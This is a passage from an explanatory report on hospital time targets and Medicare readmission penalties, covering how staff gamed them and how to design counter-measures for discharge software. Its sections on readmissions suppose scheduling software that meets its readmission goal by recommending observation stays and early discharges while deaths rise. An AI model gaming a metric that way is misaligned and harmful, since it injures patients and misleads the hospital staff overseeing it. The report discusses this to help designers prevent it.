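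Patients' predicted risk of death, based on these facts, also matched. But the prediction explains only about 6% of the variation in who dies. A low figure is normal for a rare event, but it means patients could still have differed in ways the records don't show, such as how ill they looked that evening. However, staff had little opportunity to choose between patients, because in a typical hour three or four patients in a department were approaching the limit and about as many doctors were on shift.

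The method also assumes that the rule did not slow down care for patients who left within three hours. Gruber and colleagues checked whether new arrivals waited longer when other patients were close to four hours. New arrivals likely to need three to four hours did wait longer, so doctors were taking time from them to treat patients near the limit. Patients likely to leave sooner did not wait longer.

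I trust the direction of the result more than its size. The sickest patients gained most, as we would expect if waiting harms people. But the estimate covers only the effect of the limit, with staff, software and funding held constant, at a time when departments were meeting it for close to 95% of patients. We can't infer from it what the same limit does in a department where two in five patients overrun.

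### Stopped clocks in New Zealand

In 2009 New Zealand set a target for 95% of patients to leave the emergency department within six hours. It relied on publicity and pressure from the health minister instead of fines. Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Gaming New Zealand’s Emergency Department Target*, studied four hospitals that handled over a quarter of the country's emergency visits. They combined departure records from 2007 to 2012 with 68 staff interviews. The interviewer never asked about gaming, but staff at all four hospitals brought it up.

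The most common trick was to stop the clock by recording a patient's departure while she was still there. At one hospital, a patient could disappear from the emergency department's screen well before she reached the ward, and the ward nurses expecting her did not know where she was. An interviewee there called the practice unsafe. A four-hour or six-hour score can't reveal this danger, because the false record improves the score.

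False times show up as an excess of visits recorded as lasting exactly 360 minutes. Of the visits that last between 360 and 369 minutes, about a tenth should last exactly 360. At these hospitals the share ranged from 11% to 38%, according to *Games People Play* (Lines, 2020), a commentary on the study.

Staff also moved patients who were about to exceed the time limit into short-stay units, where their time no longer counted towards the target. These units can be appropriate for patients who need overnight observation, but a staff member at one hospital called its unit a "dumping ground" for patients near six hours. Surgical patients who arrived at ten at night would move to that unit just before four in the morning because no surgical registrar was working.

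At another hospital, 24% of recorded emergency visits in 2012 lasted less than 15 minutes. Most of these patients had been referred by a family doctor and went straight to the short-stay unit, so emergency staff never looked after them. Leaving out the very short visits would have lowered the hospital's six-hour figure only slightly, from the 97.8% it reported at the end of that year to about 97.1%.

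Tenbensel and colleagues found that the target's real improvements came in the first 18 months and that gaming grew afterwards, as new short-stay units opened and hospitals got close to 95%. The hospital furthest from the target gamed comparatively little, partly because its clinicians resisted. Differences between the hospitals had more to do with senior managers than with nurses' honesty. The researchers recommend independently checking the recorded times and revising a target once it shows signs of losing its effect, which may happen after only two or three years.

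Some English hospitals also gamed targets by keeping patients in ambulances so that the clock would not start, and some hired "hello nurses", who greeted patients within a prescribed time and did nothing else for them.

A spike before the limit does not prove that records are false, however. In England, the spike came with changes in admissions, tests and deaths, which altering departure times could not produce. Gruber and colleagues also looked at the final digits of English waiting times and concluded that hospitals had miscoded less than 1% of them. The true share may be higher, because this check can miss a false time such as 3 hours 47 minutes, whose final digit does not look suspicious.

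### Benefit, harm and no effect elsewhere

The Critical Intelligence Unit's *Time-based targets for ED stays* (2024), an evidence brief from New South Wales, summarises research from Australia and other countries. It cites a 2021 review that found lower mortality, less crowding and faster assessment after health systems introduced time targets. An earlier review found shorter stays and better access, but also manipulated data and more pressure on staff. Most of these studies are observational, and many only compare the years before and after, so improvements in medicine may account for some of the benefit.

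A third review, of interviews with emergency staff, helps explain these mixed results. Staff thought targets improved care where the whole hospital took responsibility for moving patients on, but did harm where managers put the target ahead of patients or did not provide the resources to meet it.

In interviews for *Empathy and Efficiency in Healthcare at Times of Austerity*, English doctors and nurses felt that the four-hour rule had spared patients long waits. But trainees lost practice in skills such as complex stitching, because departments under time pressure passed patients who needed them to other specialties. A score based on current waits does not measure this loss of training.

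A very loose limit may have no visible effect. South Korea asked hospitals to ensure that 95% of patients left the emergency department within 24 hours. At the hospital studied in *Impact of the 24-hour time target policy for emergency departments*, the median stay then rose from 3.9 to 4.5 hours, while the number of patients rose by 22%. Three-quarters of patients had already been leaving within 7.6 hours, so the limit gave staff no reason to hurry most of them.

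### One bed and two patients

The trouble with a threshold is clearest when two patients need the same bed. Patient A has waited 3 hours 50 minutes. Patient B is sicker and has waited 5 hours. One ward bed is free now, and the next will be free in an hour and a half.

If patient A takes the bed, she leaves within four hours, and patient B leaves after 6 hours 30 minutes. If B takes it, A leaves after 5 hours 20 minutes, and both overrun the limit. A system scored on the four-hour limit therefore gives the bed to A. B's breach already counts, so making her wait longer does not change the score.

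To compare this with other scores, suppose each additional hour of waiting raises A's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points and B's by 0.4.

| Score | Bed to A | Bed to B | Who gets the bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who leave within four hours | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | A |
| Average wait | 5 h 10 min | 5 h 10 min | Tie |
| Penalty points: 1 for passing four hours, 2 more for passing six | 3 | 2 | B |
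| Added risk of death, in percentage points | 0.60 | 0.15 | B |

The gap in the last row is 0.45 percentage points, so a system that always made the wrong choice would cause about one extra death per 220 such decisions.

The average wait is the same whichever patient goes first, because the other has to wait another hour and a half. An average includes time waited beyond four hours, so it never gives a hospital a reason to neglect B. But it gives every patient's hour the same weight, and it favours patients who can be treated quickly. If one patient needs a free treatment room for ten minutes and another needs it for an hour, seeing the quick patient first makes the other wait ten minutes, while the reverse order makes the quick patient wait an hour. A busy department that minimised its average wait would keep leaving its most complicated patients until last.

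From May 2019, 14 hospital trusts in England tested the mean time in the department as a replacement for the four-hour share, according to Nuffield Trust's *A&E waiting times* (2026), but England has kept the four-hour standard. The median would be a worse choice than the mean because it ignores how long the longest waits are. The median was 2 hours 54 minutes in December 2019 and 2 hours 59 minutes in March 2026, while the share of patients who stayed 12 hours or more about tripled over roughly the same period.

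Setting several thresholds gives a hospital a new reason to act as each one approaches. New South Wales has targets of four hours for patients who go home, six hours for those who are admitted, and 12 hours for nearly everyone. Ireland sets a stricter six-hour target for people aged 75 or over. England added a second threshold in 2025, when NHS England said that no more than 10% of patients should stay 12 hours or longer.

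In the table, B gets the bed under the second limit because she is about to pass six hours. The system still does not take into account that she is the sicker patient, and it would give her the bed even if A were the one in danger. If the next bed were only half an hour away, B would get that one before six hours, and the system would go back to giving the first bed to A. A patient who has passed the last limit is in the same position as B at the start.

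Emergency Care Access and Timeliness, a measure Medicare adopted in November 2025, has a related weakness. Reporting is voluntary for 2027 and compulsory from 2028. A visit counts against a hospital if the patient waits more than an hour for a treatment space, leaves without an examination, boards for more than four hours or spends more than eight hours in the department. Once a patient has waited 61 minutes for a treatment space, her visit already counts against the hospital, and later delays can't make its score any worse. A hospital that uses the measure to guide its software should count the four failures separately.

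A score based on clinical risk comes closest to what a hospital wants. Nuffield Trust reports that the risk of death within 30 days rises with time in the department from about two hours onwards, even after adjusting for patients' condition and background, so the harm begins well before the four-hour limit. But somebody has to estimate how fast each patient's risk is rising, and the estimate may be poor. Staff can learn to exaggerate how sick their own patients are. A patient with a painful but harmless complaint could also wait all night while more urgent cases keep arriving.

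A hospital can deal with that last problem by combining the two ideas. The system ranks patients by expected harm and adds a penalty that keeps growing the longer they wait. Squaring each wait is a simple way to do this. For A and B, the squared waits add up to 56.9 if A gets the bed and 53.4 if B does, so B comes first even without counting how ill she is. The hospital can still publish the share of patients who leave within four hours, which the public understands, without letting software optimise it.

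English doctors seem to have considered more than the threshold. They took time from new arrivals to help people near the limit, but the patients they hurried had, if anything, slightly worse medical histories. A doctor who sees that B is getting worse can ignore the score, but a program that receives only waiting times has no data on B's condition. There were also few patients like B in 2011 to 2013, when about one in twenty stayed longer than four hours. In 2025-26, 39% of patients at England's major departments did, and a program scored on the threshold would gain nothing by helping any of them after that point.

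### Full wards and the target in 2026

Emergency departments in England dealt with 74.9% of visits within four hours in 2025-26, up from a low of 70.8% in 2022-23. But 12-hour stays have risen from around 3% of visits before the pandemic to around 10%. Church (2026), in *'Immediate' action needed on A&E crisis as 'brutal' winter on the horizon*, reports for the Royal College of Emergency Medicine (RCEM) that more than 170,000 people waited longer than 12 hours in October 2026.

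Fuller wards and longer emergency stays seem to explain this better than the threshold does. The threshold gives staff no reason to hurry anyone who has passed four hours, but it was the same in 2013-14, when 95.7% of patients left in time. In its 2023 recovery plan, NHS England called bed occupancy the "key driver" of worsening performance. Hospitals employed 34% more doctors and 23% more nurses in 2025 than in 2021 without a matching improvement in waits, which suggests that staff numbers were not the main obstacle either.

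Delays in the emergency department may in turn make the wards fuller. RCEM (2026) describes research in which each hour that a patient spent waiting for a ward bed was associated with another 2.15 hours in hospital afterwards. At that rate, a patient who waited nine hours would stay about 19 hours longer. This may be partly because frail patients are harder to place and slower to recover.

The two causes leave different patterns in a hospital's data. A shortage of beds lengthens the stay of everyone who needs one, and its effect should not jump at four hours, whereas a target produces a cluster of departures just before the limit. A hospital can check whether staff are also neglecting patients who have passed the four-hour limit by looking at the order in which patients get beds. If patients at 3 hours 50 minutes regularly go ahead of sicker patients at five hours, more beds alone won't solve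 the problem.

The headline figure combines major departments, which managed 60.9% in 2025-26, with minor injury units and specialist departments, which managed 96% or more. The minor units' share of visits has grown. If the mix had stayed as it was in 2011-12, the national figure would have been about 73.5%. Treating a sprain in a minor injury unit is sensible, but the extra visits raise the national figure without shortening waits at major departments.

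NHS England also judged its interim targets on March alone. Performance reached 77.1% in March 2026, just short of the 78% target and 2.2 percentage points above the average for the year. A hospital could get a good result by making a special effort in one month, after the worst of the winter. The next target is a full-year average, which removes that opportunity.

### Forty-five minutes in a corridor

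In March 2026, NHS England's *Additional actions to virtually eliminate corridor care* set a new threshold, defining corridor care as at least 45 minutes in a clinically inappropriate area of an emergency department or ward. Ambulance handovers have the same 45-minute limit, and NHS England plans to cut both to 30 minutes in 2027/28.

Emergency doctors welcomed the attempt to measure the problem but disliked the definition. RCEM's *NHS England corridor care definition interesting but meaningful change must follow* (2026) points out that the definition excludes patients waiting for admission in areas not officially part of the department, and may exclude people on waiting-room chairs. RCEM also considers 45 minutes hard to justify and expects hospitals to manipulate the figures.

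Members of Parliament discussed the question a week later, in a hearing transcribed in Beyond the Vote's *Corridor Care* (2026). Joe Robertson, a Conservative MP, worried that hospitals would leave patients in ambulances to keep them out of the corridor count. Nicola Ranger, head of the Royal College of Nursing, replied that hospitals report ambulance delays separately, so longer delays would show in those figures. But she also described a hospital that had done brilliantly on ambulance handovers by putting five extra patients on a ward.

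Hospitals seem to have faced the same pressure nationally. According to an article summarised by Patient Safety Learning (2026), corridor care has risen steeply in the past two years as hospitals have had to unload ambulances faster, even when very busy. Measuring the two places separately makes it harder to hide patients by moving them from one to the other, but only if somebody reads both measures together.

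The first figures, for May 2026, gave a daily average of 2,241 patients in emergency department corridors and 669 on wards. RCEM's *Corridor care data welcome but accuracy and action are essential* (2026) calculates that this is about one emergency patient in 21. RCEM's own survey of senior doctors found one in five in August 2025. The survey covered a single day and did not use the new definition, so the difference does not prove that hospitals are hiding patients. But 30 trusts reported no corridor care, incomplete figures or nothing at all, so the official count could well be too low.

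The count also doesn't distinguish 45 minutes in a corridor from a much longer stay, an objection the BMA, the doctors' union, raises in *The Government must not let corridor care commitments slide*. As in the two-patient problem, if one proper space becomes free, a system scored on the count will give it to someone who has been in the corridor for 40 minutes rather than someone who has been there since yesterday. Counting the hours patients spend in corridors would remove that incentive, because every further hour would add to the total.

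The government had promised to end corridor care by 2029. On 6 December 2026, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Secretary sets plan for NHS to eradicate corridor care* (2026) announced a plan to end it sooner. The tighter deadline makes it more urgent to decide what hospitals should count as corridor care, because the quickest way to reach zero is to move patients somewhere the definition leaves out.

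## Adding a counter-measure: lessons from readmission penalties

A hospital that rewards speed can add a counter-measure, a second measure meant to reveal harm caused by pursuing the first. For early discharge the obvious choice is readmissions, which hospitals already record for billing. The US government has fined hospitals for readmissions since October 2012. Researchers still disagree about how much of the later fall in readmissions was real and whether more patients died as a result. Much of the disagreement is about what the measure leaves out, and a designer needs to know these omissions before telling software to shorten stays without raising readmissions.

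### How Medicare sets the fine

CMS is the agency that runs Medicare. Its *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* lists the conditions and operations that count: heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, coronary bypass surgery, and planned hip or knee replacement. CMS counts any unplanned return within 30 days of discharge, to the same hospital or another, whatever the reason, so if a heart failure patient breaks her hip three weeks after discharge and returns to hospital, that counts as a readmission.

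For each condition, CMS calculates an excess readmission ratio:

excess readmission ratio = predicted readmissions / expected readmissions

Both numbers come from a statistical model, which the consultancy Health Policy Alternatives (2026) describes in its summary of this year's rules. The expected number is how many of the hospital's patients would return if an average hospital had treated them, given their ages and illnesses. The predicted number reflects the hospital's own record, but the model moves it partway towards the national average so that a few unlucky returns at a small hospital don't count too much. If a hospital treats 200 heart failure patients over two years and 46 come back, the predicted number might be 44 and the expected number 40, which gives a ratio of 1.10.

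CMS compares this ratio with the median for hospitals that treat a similar share of poor patients. If the median is 1.00, the hospital is 0.10 over. CMS multiplies the excess by the share of the hospital's Medicare payments that comes from heart failure, say 5%, which gives a cut of 0.5%. (CMS also makes a small adjustment to keep the programme's total savings constant.) It does the same for the other conditions, adds up the results and caps the total at 3%. The cut applies to the base payment for every inpatient in traditional Medicare that year, including those without heart disease.

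The fine can be much larger than the payment for a readmission. Suppose the hospital's base payments are $20 million a year, of which $1 million is for 100 heart failure stays at $10,000 each. A 0.5% cut costs it $100,000 a year. It had four excess readmissions in two years, or two a year, so each cost it $50,000, five times the payment for a stay. The multiple is one divided by the expected readmission rate, which is 20% in this example. A hospital above the median has a strong reason to avoid the next readmission by whatever means it has. A hospital well below the median has no financial reason to prevent one more, and the four-hour rule has the same weakness.

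*Medicare penalizes more hospitals for readmissions* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reports that CMS fined 2,334 hospitals, or 80%, for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, up from 78% the year before. Most fines are small. For fiscal 2026, 8.1% of hospitals lost 1% or more and 70.1% lost less than that, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

The 80% figure results largely from the formula rather than from how well American hospitals perform. About half of the hospitals in any group are above the group's median for a given condition, and most hospitals are measured on several conditions, so they have several chances to be above it. If every hospital improved by the same amount, CMS would fine about as many as before.

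The 2027 fines are the first to use records of patients in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that Medicare pays to cover people. These plans now cover more than half of all Medicare beneficiaries, according to CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), so the counter-measure had come to leave out most of the people it was meant to protect. RISE Health's *CMS issues final rule for inpatient, long-term care hospitals* adds that CMS shortened the performance period from three years to two, which makes the results more current but leaves fewer patients in each hospital's figures. The AHA, the hospitals' trade association, noted that CMS did not adopt its own proposal to include payments for Medicare Advantage patients when it calculates excess readmissions. A Medicare Advantage patient who is readmitted can therefore now raise the hospital's ratio, but the money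 at stake still depends on traditional Medicare payments.

Sepsis will be the seventh condition. Hospitals will get private reports on it for fiscal 2028 and 2029, and CMS will count it towards fines from 2030.

### Returns that are not admissions

Readmission rates were flat before Congress passed the law in 2010 and began to fall soon afterwards, two years before the first fines. Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018) calculated in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality* that the rate for heart failure fell by 0.085 percentage points a month between April 2010 and September 2012. This quick fall may not be a success, because a hospital can also treat returning patients without admitting them.

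An observation stay is a hospital stay billed as outpatient care. The patient may be in an ordinary ward, cared for by the same nurses as the inpatients. CMS does not count a readmission when a discharged inpatient returns under observation. It also does not track patients after a first stay under observation, so their returns do not affect the ratio, however many there are.

Sabbatini, Joynt-Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays*, measured how much the fall in readmissions depended on leaving out observation stays. They used 8.9 million Medicare hospital stays to compare the 15 months before the law with the period from October 2012 to the end of 2015, when fines applied. For heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia together, readmissions fell from 22.14% to 20.65% under the official definition. When the researchers included observation stays,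 both as first stays and as returns, the rate fell less than half as much, from 23.32% to 22.66%.

They also compared these three conditions with others that carried no fine. Under the official definition, the three improved by 0.35 points more, equivalent to about 40,000 fewer hospital stays a year. When observation stays were included, the other conditions improved slightly more, although the difference could be due to chance.

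This second result is less solid than the first. Among patients whose first stay was an ordinary admission, Sabbatini and colleagues found that all returns to a bed, including for observation, fell by 0.72 points for the targeted conditions, 0.31 points more than for the other conditions. The difference disappears only when the comparison includes patients whose first stay was under observation, who made up about a fifth of stays for the other conditions by the end of the study period. Hospitals may also have improved discharge for all patients, and comparing conditions within a hospital would then hide part of the programme's benefit. But the researchers found larger decreases at hospitals exempt from the programme and cite a similar decrease in Canada, which had no such fines. Both suggest that readmissions would have dropped somewhat without the programme.

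Most of the growth in observation stays was probably not gaming. During the same years, Medicare's auditors were refusing to pay for short admissions, and a new rule advised hospitals against admitting patients likely to stay fewer than two midnights. If hospitals had been gaming the penalties, readmissions should have fallen more where observation grew most. Zuckerman, Sheingold and colleagues (2016) looked for this pattern in *Readmissions, Observation, and the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* and did not find it. A 2023 editorial, *Health care policy that relies on poor measurement is ineffective*, describes later work by Wright and colleagues that reached a similar conclusion. Observation rose from 2.2% to 4.0% of stays for the three fined conditions and from 4.2% to 5.8% for others.

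*The Effect Of The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* (Albritton, Belnap and Savitz, 2018) compared the use of observation just before and just after the 30-day cutoff for fines. Heart failure patients who return on day 29 are much like those who return on day 31, but only the earlier return can cost the hospital money. If hospitals were avoiding the fine, they would be expected to use observation more just before the cutoff. Hospitals overall did not, but at those that had not been fined, observation was 5.4% more common just before the cutoff. Perhaps those hospitals avoided the fine partly because of how they classified patients, though a result confined to one subgroup can easily be due to chance.

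The motive hardly matters to a designer, because a program that has to keep readmissions low, and can influence whether a patient is an inpatient or under observation, will score better by recommending observation. It can learn to do this without any intention to cheat if its records link observation with fewer counted readmissions.

Readmission rates also leave out patients who return to the emergency department, get treated and go home. Wadhera, Joynt Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Hospital revisits within 30 days after discharge*, counted all the ways patients came back between 2012 and 2015. For every 100 discharges, readmissions fell by 0.023 a month, but emergency visits that ended with the patient going home rose by 0.023 and observation stays by 0.022. Over the whole period, this added up to about one extra return per 100 discharges, even as the official measure improved. Over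 a longer run of Medicare records, total returns fell for heart failure and pneumonia, so the increase may be limited to those years.

The gap also affects people whose first stay was under observation. An earlier Healthcare Dive brief describes research covering nine years, during which the readmission rate after ordinary admissions fell from 17.8% to 15.5% while the rate after observation stays rose from 10.9% to 14.8%. A hospital that tracked only the first rate would have missed the rise in the second.

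### Sicker on paper, and fewer admitted

A hospital can also lower its ratio by raising the denominator, the expected number of readmissions. In the example above, that number was 40. If staff record more of the illnesses their patients already have, the same patients look sicker and the expected number might rise to 44. The ratio then falls from 1.10 to about 1.00 and the fine disappears, although just as many people come back. The extra diagnoses may all be true. Software that reads notes and suggests diagnoses to bill for could have this effect across a whole hospital without anyone thinking of it as a readmissions project.

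Something similar happened nationally in 2011, when Medicare's claims forms began to take 25 diagnoses instead of nine. Patients seemed to become sicker, so readmission rates adjusted for sickness seemed to fall. Sabbatini and colleagues cite studies that attribute between half and two-thirds of the drop after the law to this change. It distorted comparisons between years more than it distorted the fines, because CMS compares hospitals over the same period and all of them had the longer form. A hospital gained an advantage only if it listed more diagnoses than its peers.

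Coding can't fully explain the fall in readmissions, because it does not affect unadjusted rates and those fell too. Khera and colleagues found that between 2006 and 2014 the raw readmission rate dropped from 18.9% to 16.0% after heart attack, from 23.0% to 21.4% after heart failure and from 17.4% to 16.5% after pneumonia. Coding also doesn't explain the effect of observation stays. Sabbatini and colleagues used only the first nine diagnoses on each claim, so the loss they found is in addition to whatever coding accounts for.

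Readmissions also depend on emergency department doctors, who decide whether a returning patient needs a bed. The economist Atul Gupta studied these decisions in *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* (2021). He compared how hospitals responded to the penalty programme, because some stood to lose much more than others when it began. He concluded that the penalty explained about two-thirds of the fall in readmissions. Part of that effect came from better care, and part from hospitals admitting fewer of the patients who came back. Deaths after heart attack also fell.

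This is the best evidence that the programme did some good, because it compares hospitals that had different amounts to lose and doesn't rely only on a change over time. Such comparisons can still mislead, because hospitals with bad readmission rates in one period have often been partly unlucky, and their rates tend to improve in the next whether or not anybody fines them.

Admitting fewer returning patients isn't necessarily bad for them. Someone with heart failure who has put on three kilos of fluid may need a larger dose of her diuretic and a phone call the next day, and a week in bed would harm her. But the same incentive also encourages hospitals to send home a patient who looks well enough at eleven at night but isn't, and both decisions count as successes in the readmission rate.

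### The dispute over deaths

Death is the most troubling way for the readmission rate to fall, because a patient who dies at home counts as not readmitted. The calculation excludes patients who die during the first stay, and the new sepsis measure also excludes those discharged to a hospice.

In *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Implementation* (2018), cardiologist Ankur Gupta and colleagues raised concerns about the programme's effect on patients with heart failure. They studied 115,245 Medicare patients at 416 hospitals in a heart failure registry. From the years before the programme to the years when hospitals were fined, readmissions within 30 days fell from 20.0% to 18.4%, while deaths within 30 days rose from 7.2% to 8.6%. Deaths within a year rose from 31.3% to 36.3%.

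The extra deaths could explain some of that fall in readmissions, but how much depends on how likely those patients were to be readmitted. If all of them would otherwise have been readmitted, their deaths account for 1.4 of the 1.6 points. If they were no more likely to be readmitted than other patients, their deaths account for about 0.3 points.

Khera and colleagues object that the registry's patients may not represent the country, because hospitals join voluntarily. A comparison of two periods also includes any rise already under way, and deaths after heart failure were rising before 2010.

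Wadhera, Joynt Maddox and colleagues addressed both problems in a second paper, *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries* (2018), using 8.3 million Medicare stays from 2005 to 2015. They separated deaths by whether the patient had been readmitted, as MDedge's *Summaries of Must-Read Clinical Literature, Guidelines, and FDA Actions* describes. They then divided the decade into four periods of two and a half years and asked whether deaths within 30 days of discharge rose faster after the law than before it.

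For heart failure, the death rate rose by 0.27 percentage points between the first two periods, then by 0.49 when the law passed and by 0.52 when fines began. The last two increases were 0.22 and 0.25 points above the earlier trend. For pneumonia, the corresponding excesses were 0.22 and 0.40 points. Deaths after heart attack did not rise. An excess of 0.25 points means one more death for every 400 patients, which is far smaller than the increase in the registry but amounts to many deaths across Medicare. Most of the increase was among patients who died without being readmitted, as one would expect if hospitals were turning away people who needed admission.

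Two studies from a group at Yale found no such link. *Association of Changing Hospital Readmission Rates With Mortality Rates After Hospital Discharge* (Dharmarajan, Wang and colleagues, 2017) compared changes in readmissions and deaths within hospitals from 2008 to 2014. If cutting readmissions kills people, deaths should rise most where readmissions fell most. The study found very weak correlations in the opposite direction, about 0.07 for heart attack and heart failure and 0.11 for pneumonia, so hospitals that cut readmissions did slightly better on deaths, if anything. This is reassuring about hospitals that succeeded in cutting readmissions, but less so about any that turned patients away and still failed to bring their rate down.

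Khera and colleagues answered that point by including every hospital. They fitted straight lines to monthly death rates from 2006 to 2014, allowing the slope to change in April 2010, after the law passed, and in October 2012, when fines began. Their data covered 1.7 million stays for heart attack, 4 million for heart failure and 3.5 million for pneumonia. None of the slopes for deaths after discharge changed significantly at either date.

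The researchers did find a change in the trend for deaths during the stay. In-hospital deaths from heart attack had been falling by 0.021 points a month, stopped falling when the law passed, and resumed falling at the same pace when fines began. Heart failure showed the same pattern. It is hard to see how a fine for readmissions would cause this, and the change disappeared when they combined deaths during the stay with deaths in the month after discharge.

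An average can also hide different effects in different groups. *Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older* compared actual heart attack deaths with a projection of the earlier trend. By the time of the fines, deaths were close to the projection for white patients and 1.52 points below it for Black patients, though the gap for Black patients could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 3 points.

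### Why the same records give different answers

Using largely the same Medicare claims, Wadhera and colleagues reported a significant rise in the death rate among heart failure patients and Khera and colleagues reported no significant change, but the second result does not rule out the first. Khera and colleagues' central estimate is that the death rate rose 0.006 points a month faster after the law passed, which would put it an average of 0.09 points above the old trend over the next two and a half years. The upper end of their margin of error would put it 0.23 points above, slightly more than Wadhera and colleagues' figure of 0.22.

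The two studies do disagree about pneumonia, mostly because they estimated different trends before 2010. Wadhera and colleagues found that the death rate was nearly flat in those years, rising by 0.04 points from one period to the next. Khera and colleagues' trend rises by 0.15 points over the same length of time, so an increase after 2010 looks more like a continuation of it. The two groups started from different dates and adjusted for patients' illnesses in different ways. With an effect this small, even a modest disagreement about what would have happened without the penalties is enough to change the conclusion.

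Measured mortality also depends on whether counting starts at admission or discharge. Between 2006 and 2014, heart failure deaths in hospital fell from 4.3% to 3.5%, while deaths in the month after discharge rose from 7.4% to 9.2%. Some of this rise may have occurred because dying patients went home or to a hospice sooner, and so died after discharge instead of in hospital. A count that starts at discharge records these as additional deaths. Wadhera and colleagues also counted deaths within 45 days of admission and found no significant increase for any of the three conditions once fines began.

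Hospitals also admitted fewer people with heart failure and pneumonia over time, and those they admitted were sicker. When a hospital moves its milder cases to observation, the death rate and average length of stay among the remaining inpatients both rise, even though nobody is worse off.

Claims also don't normally record why people died or what care they had chosen at the end of life. A man who dies at home because he declined another admission looks the same in the data as one who dies there because a doctor sent him away, and changing the statistical model won't separate the two cases.

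The evidence makes a large national rise in deaths unlikely. For heart failure, an increase of 0.2 or 0.25 percentage points remains possible, and the programme was not designed to detect it. A hospital that plans to use readmissions as the safeguard on its own software should expect its figures to be at least as ambiguous, because it will have far fewer patients.

### What the counter-measure has to count

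This example uses an invented cohort of 1,000 patients who all leave hospital alive. It compares usual practice, where doctors choose the discharge day, with a schedule set by software that aims for a shorter average stay and fewer readmissions. Each patient appears in one row of outcomes, covering the 30 days after discharge.

| Outcome | Usual practice | Software's schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Readmitted, survived | 170 | 140 |
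| Readmitted, died | 20 | 15 |
| Observation stay only, survived | 20 | 50 |
| Emergency visit only, survived | 50 | 75 |
| Died without readmission | 40 | 60 |
| None of these | 700 | 660 |
| Average first stay | 5.0 days | 4.5 days |
| Readmission rate | 19.0% | 15.5% |
| All returns and deaths | 30.0% | 34.0% |

The software achieves both goals. If the expected number of readmissions is 190, the hospital's ratio drops from 1.00 to about 0.82. But 40 more patients have come back or died, and total deaths have risen from 60 to 75. The counter-measure did not stop the software from doing harm, because the harm occurred in the rows that neither goal included.

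A manager who checked bed use would not notice the harm either. The shorter stays save 500 bed days. If a readmission uses ten bed days, an observation stay one and an emergency visit half of one, the change in returns to hospital saves about 300 more. The schedule is bad only because of the deaths, which add no bed days.

The counter-measure needs to include every unplanned return to any hospital, whether the hospital calls it an admission, an observation stay or an emergency visit. It should follow every patient whose stay the software can affect, whoever their insurer is, including those whose first stay was under observation. Otherwise the software can improve its score by moving patients out of the group being measured.

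The counter-measure also needs to count deaths wherever they happen, starting from admission. If counting starts at discharge, the measure includes a dying patient who is sent home early but misses one who is kept on the ward until he dies. Using a fixed period from admission, such as 45 days, treats both deaths the same way.

Adding returns and deaths together is still not enough for a system that searches hard for a better score, because an emergency visit and a death each count as one in the table's last row. A schedule that prevented 20 emergency visits and caused 20 deaths at home would leave the total unchanged. The hospital can give deaths a much greater weight, as in the earlier discharge formula, or set a separate limit on them. The combined count is still useful, because deaths are rare enough that a real increase in a single hospital can look like chance.

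Medicare already collects most of this information but keeps it in separate programmes. Its "excess days in acute care" measures add up the time patients spend in emergency visits, observation and readmissions after discharge. These measures are part of a scheme that rewards hospitals for submitting data, regardless of the results. Death rates are part of another scheme, in which every hospital contributes 2% of its base payments to a pool and earns money back according to its score. The score is based on four groups of measures, one of which covers both deaths and surgical complications. A hospital can lose up to 3% for readmissions alone, so under these schemes preventing a readmission may well be worth more money to it than preventing a death.

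Maryland, which is exempt from the national fines, has gone further. The readmissions work of the state's hospital regulator, HSCRC, includes an excess-days measure covering all insurers. HSCRC is also considering whether its own incentive scheme should count emergency and observation returns as well as readmissions. Counting days does not by itself account for deaths, because a patient who dies at home uses no more hospital days.

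The adjustment for how sick patients are needs protection too. CMS's sepsis measure does not adjust for complications that arise during the first stay, so a hospital gets no credit for making a patient sicker. A hospital can go further and adjust only for diagnoses recorded before the patient arrived, which neither its staff nor its software can add to afterwards. If the adjusted rate improves while the raw rate stays the same, someone should check whether patients are sicker than before or are only being recorded as sicker.

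## Choosing what the model learns to predict

A hospital can set a sensible target, add a good counter-measure and still train its software to predict the wrong thing. Developers train a discharge model on past patients, giving it facts about each one (the inputs) and the outcome it should predict (the label). The label might be how many days the patient stayed, or whether the patient went home within 48 hours. The choice of label largely determines which patients staff see at the top of the list each morning.

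### How a discharge model works

*Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at a Large Hospital Network* (Na, Villalobos Carballo and colleagues, 2023) describes a prediction system used by Hartford HealthCare in Connecticut across seven hospitals with more than 2,400 beds. A program starts copying data from patients' electronic records at midnight, and the new data arrive by 7:40 a.m. The inputs include blood tests, temperature, breathing rate, current ward, age, earlier admissions and the day of the week.

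Each row of the training data describes one patient on one day. The woman with pneumonia, who stayed seven days, would contribute about seven rows, and the label in each would record whether she went home within 48 hours. The model combines many small decision trees into one probability, which the software recalculates every day. For one real patient, this probability fell from 34% to 9% overnight as the patient got worse, and had risen to 61% by the day the patient went home.

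Training a model on one row per patient per day gives long-stay patients more influence, because someone who stays three weeks appears about twenty times. Wei, Gay and colleagues (2025), in *Concurrent prediction of in-hospital mortality and length of stay*, built models for four hospitals in Oxfordshire. The median emergency stay there was 2.2 days, but the median time left in hospital across the daily rows was 5.9 days.

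Developers also have to check when staff enter each piece of data. The Oxford models used diagnosis codes that the hospitals record only at discharge. Wei and colleagues argue that doctors probably knew the diagnoses earlier, but a model on a live ward would perform worse than it did in testing unless someone entered them in time.

### How accurate the models are

The usual measure of accuracy is the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the chance that the model gave a patient who went home within 48 hours a higher probability of doing so than a patient who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

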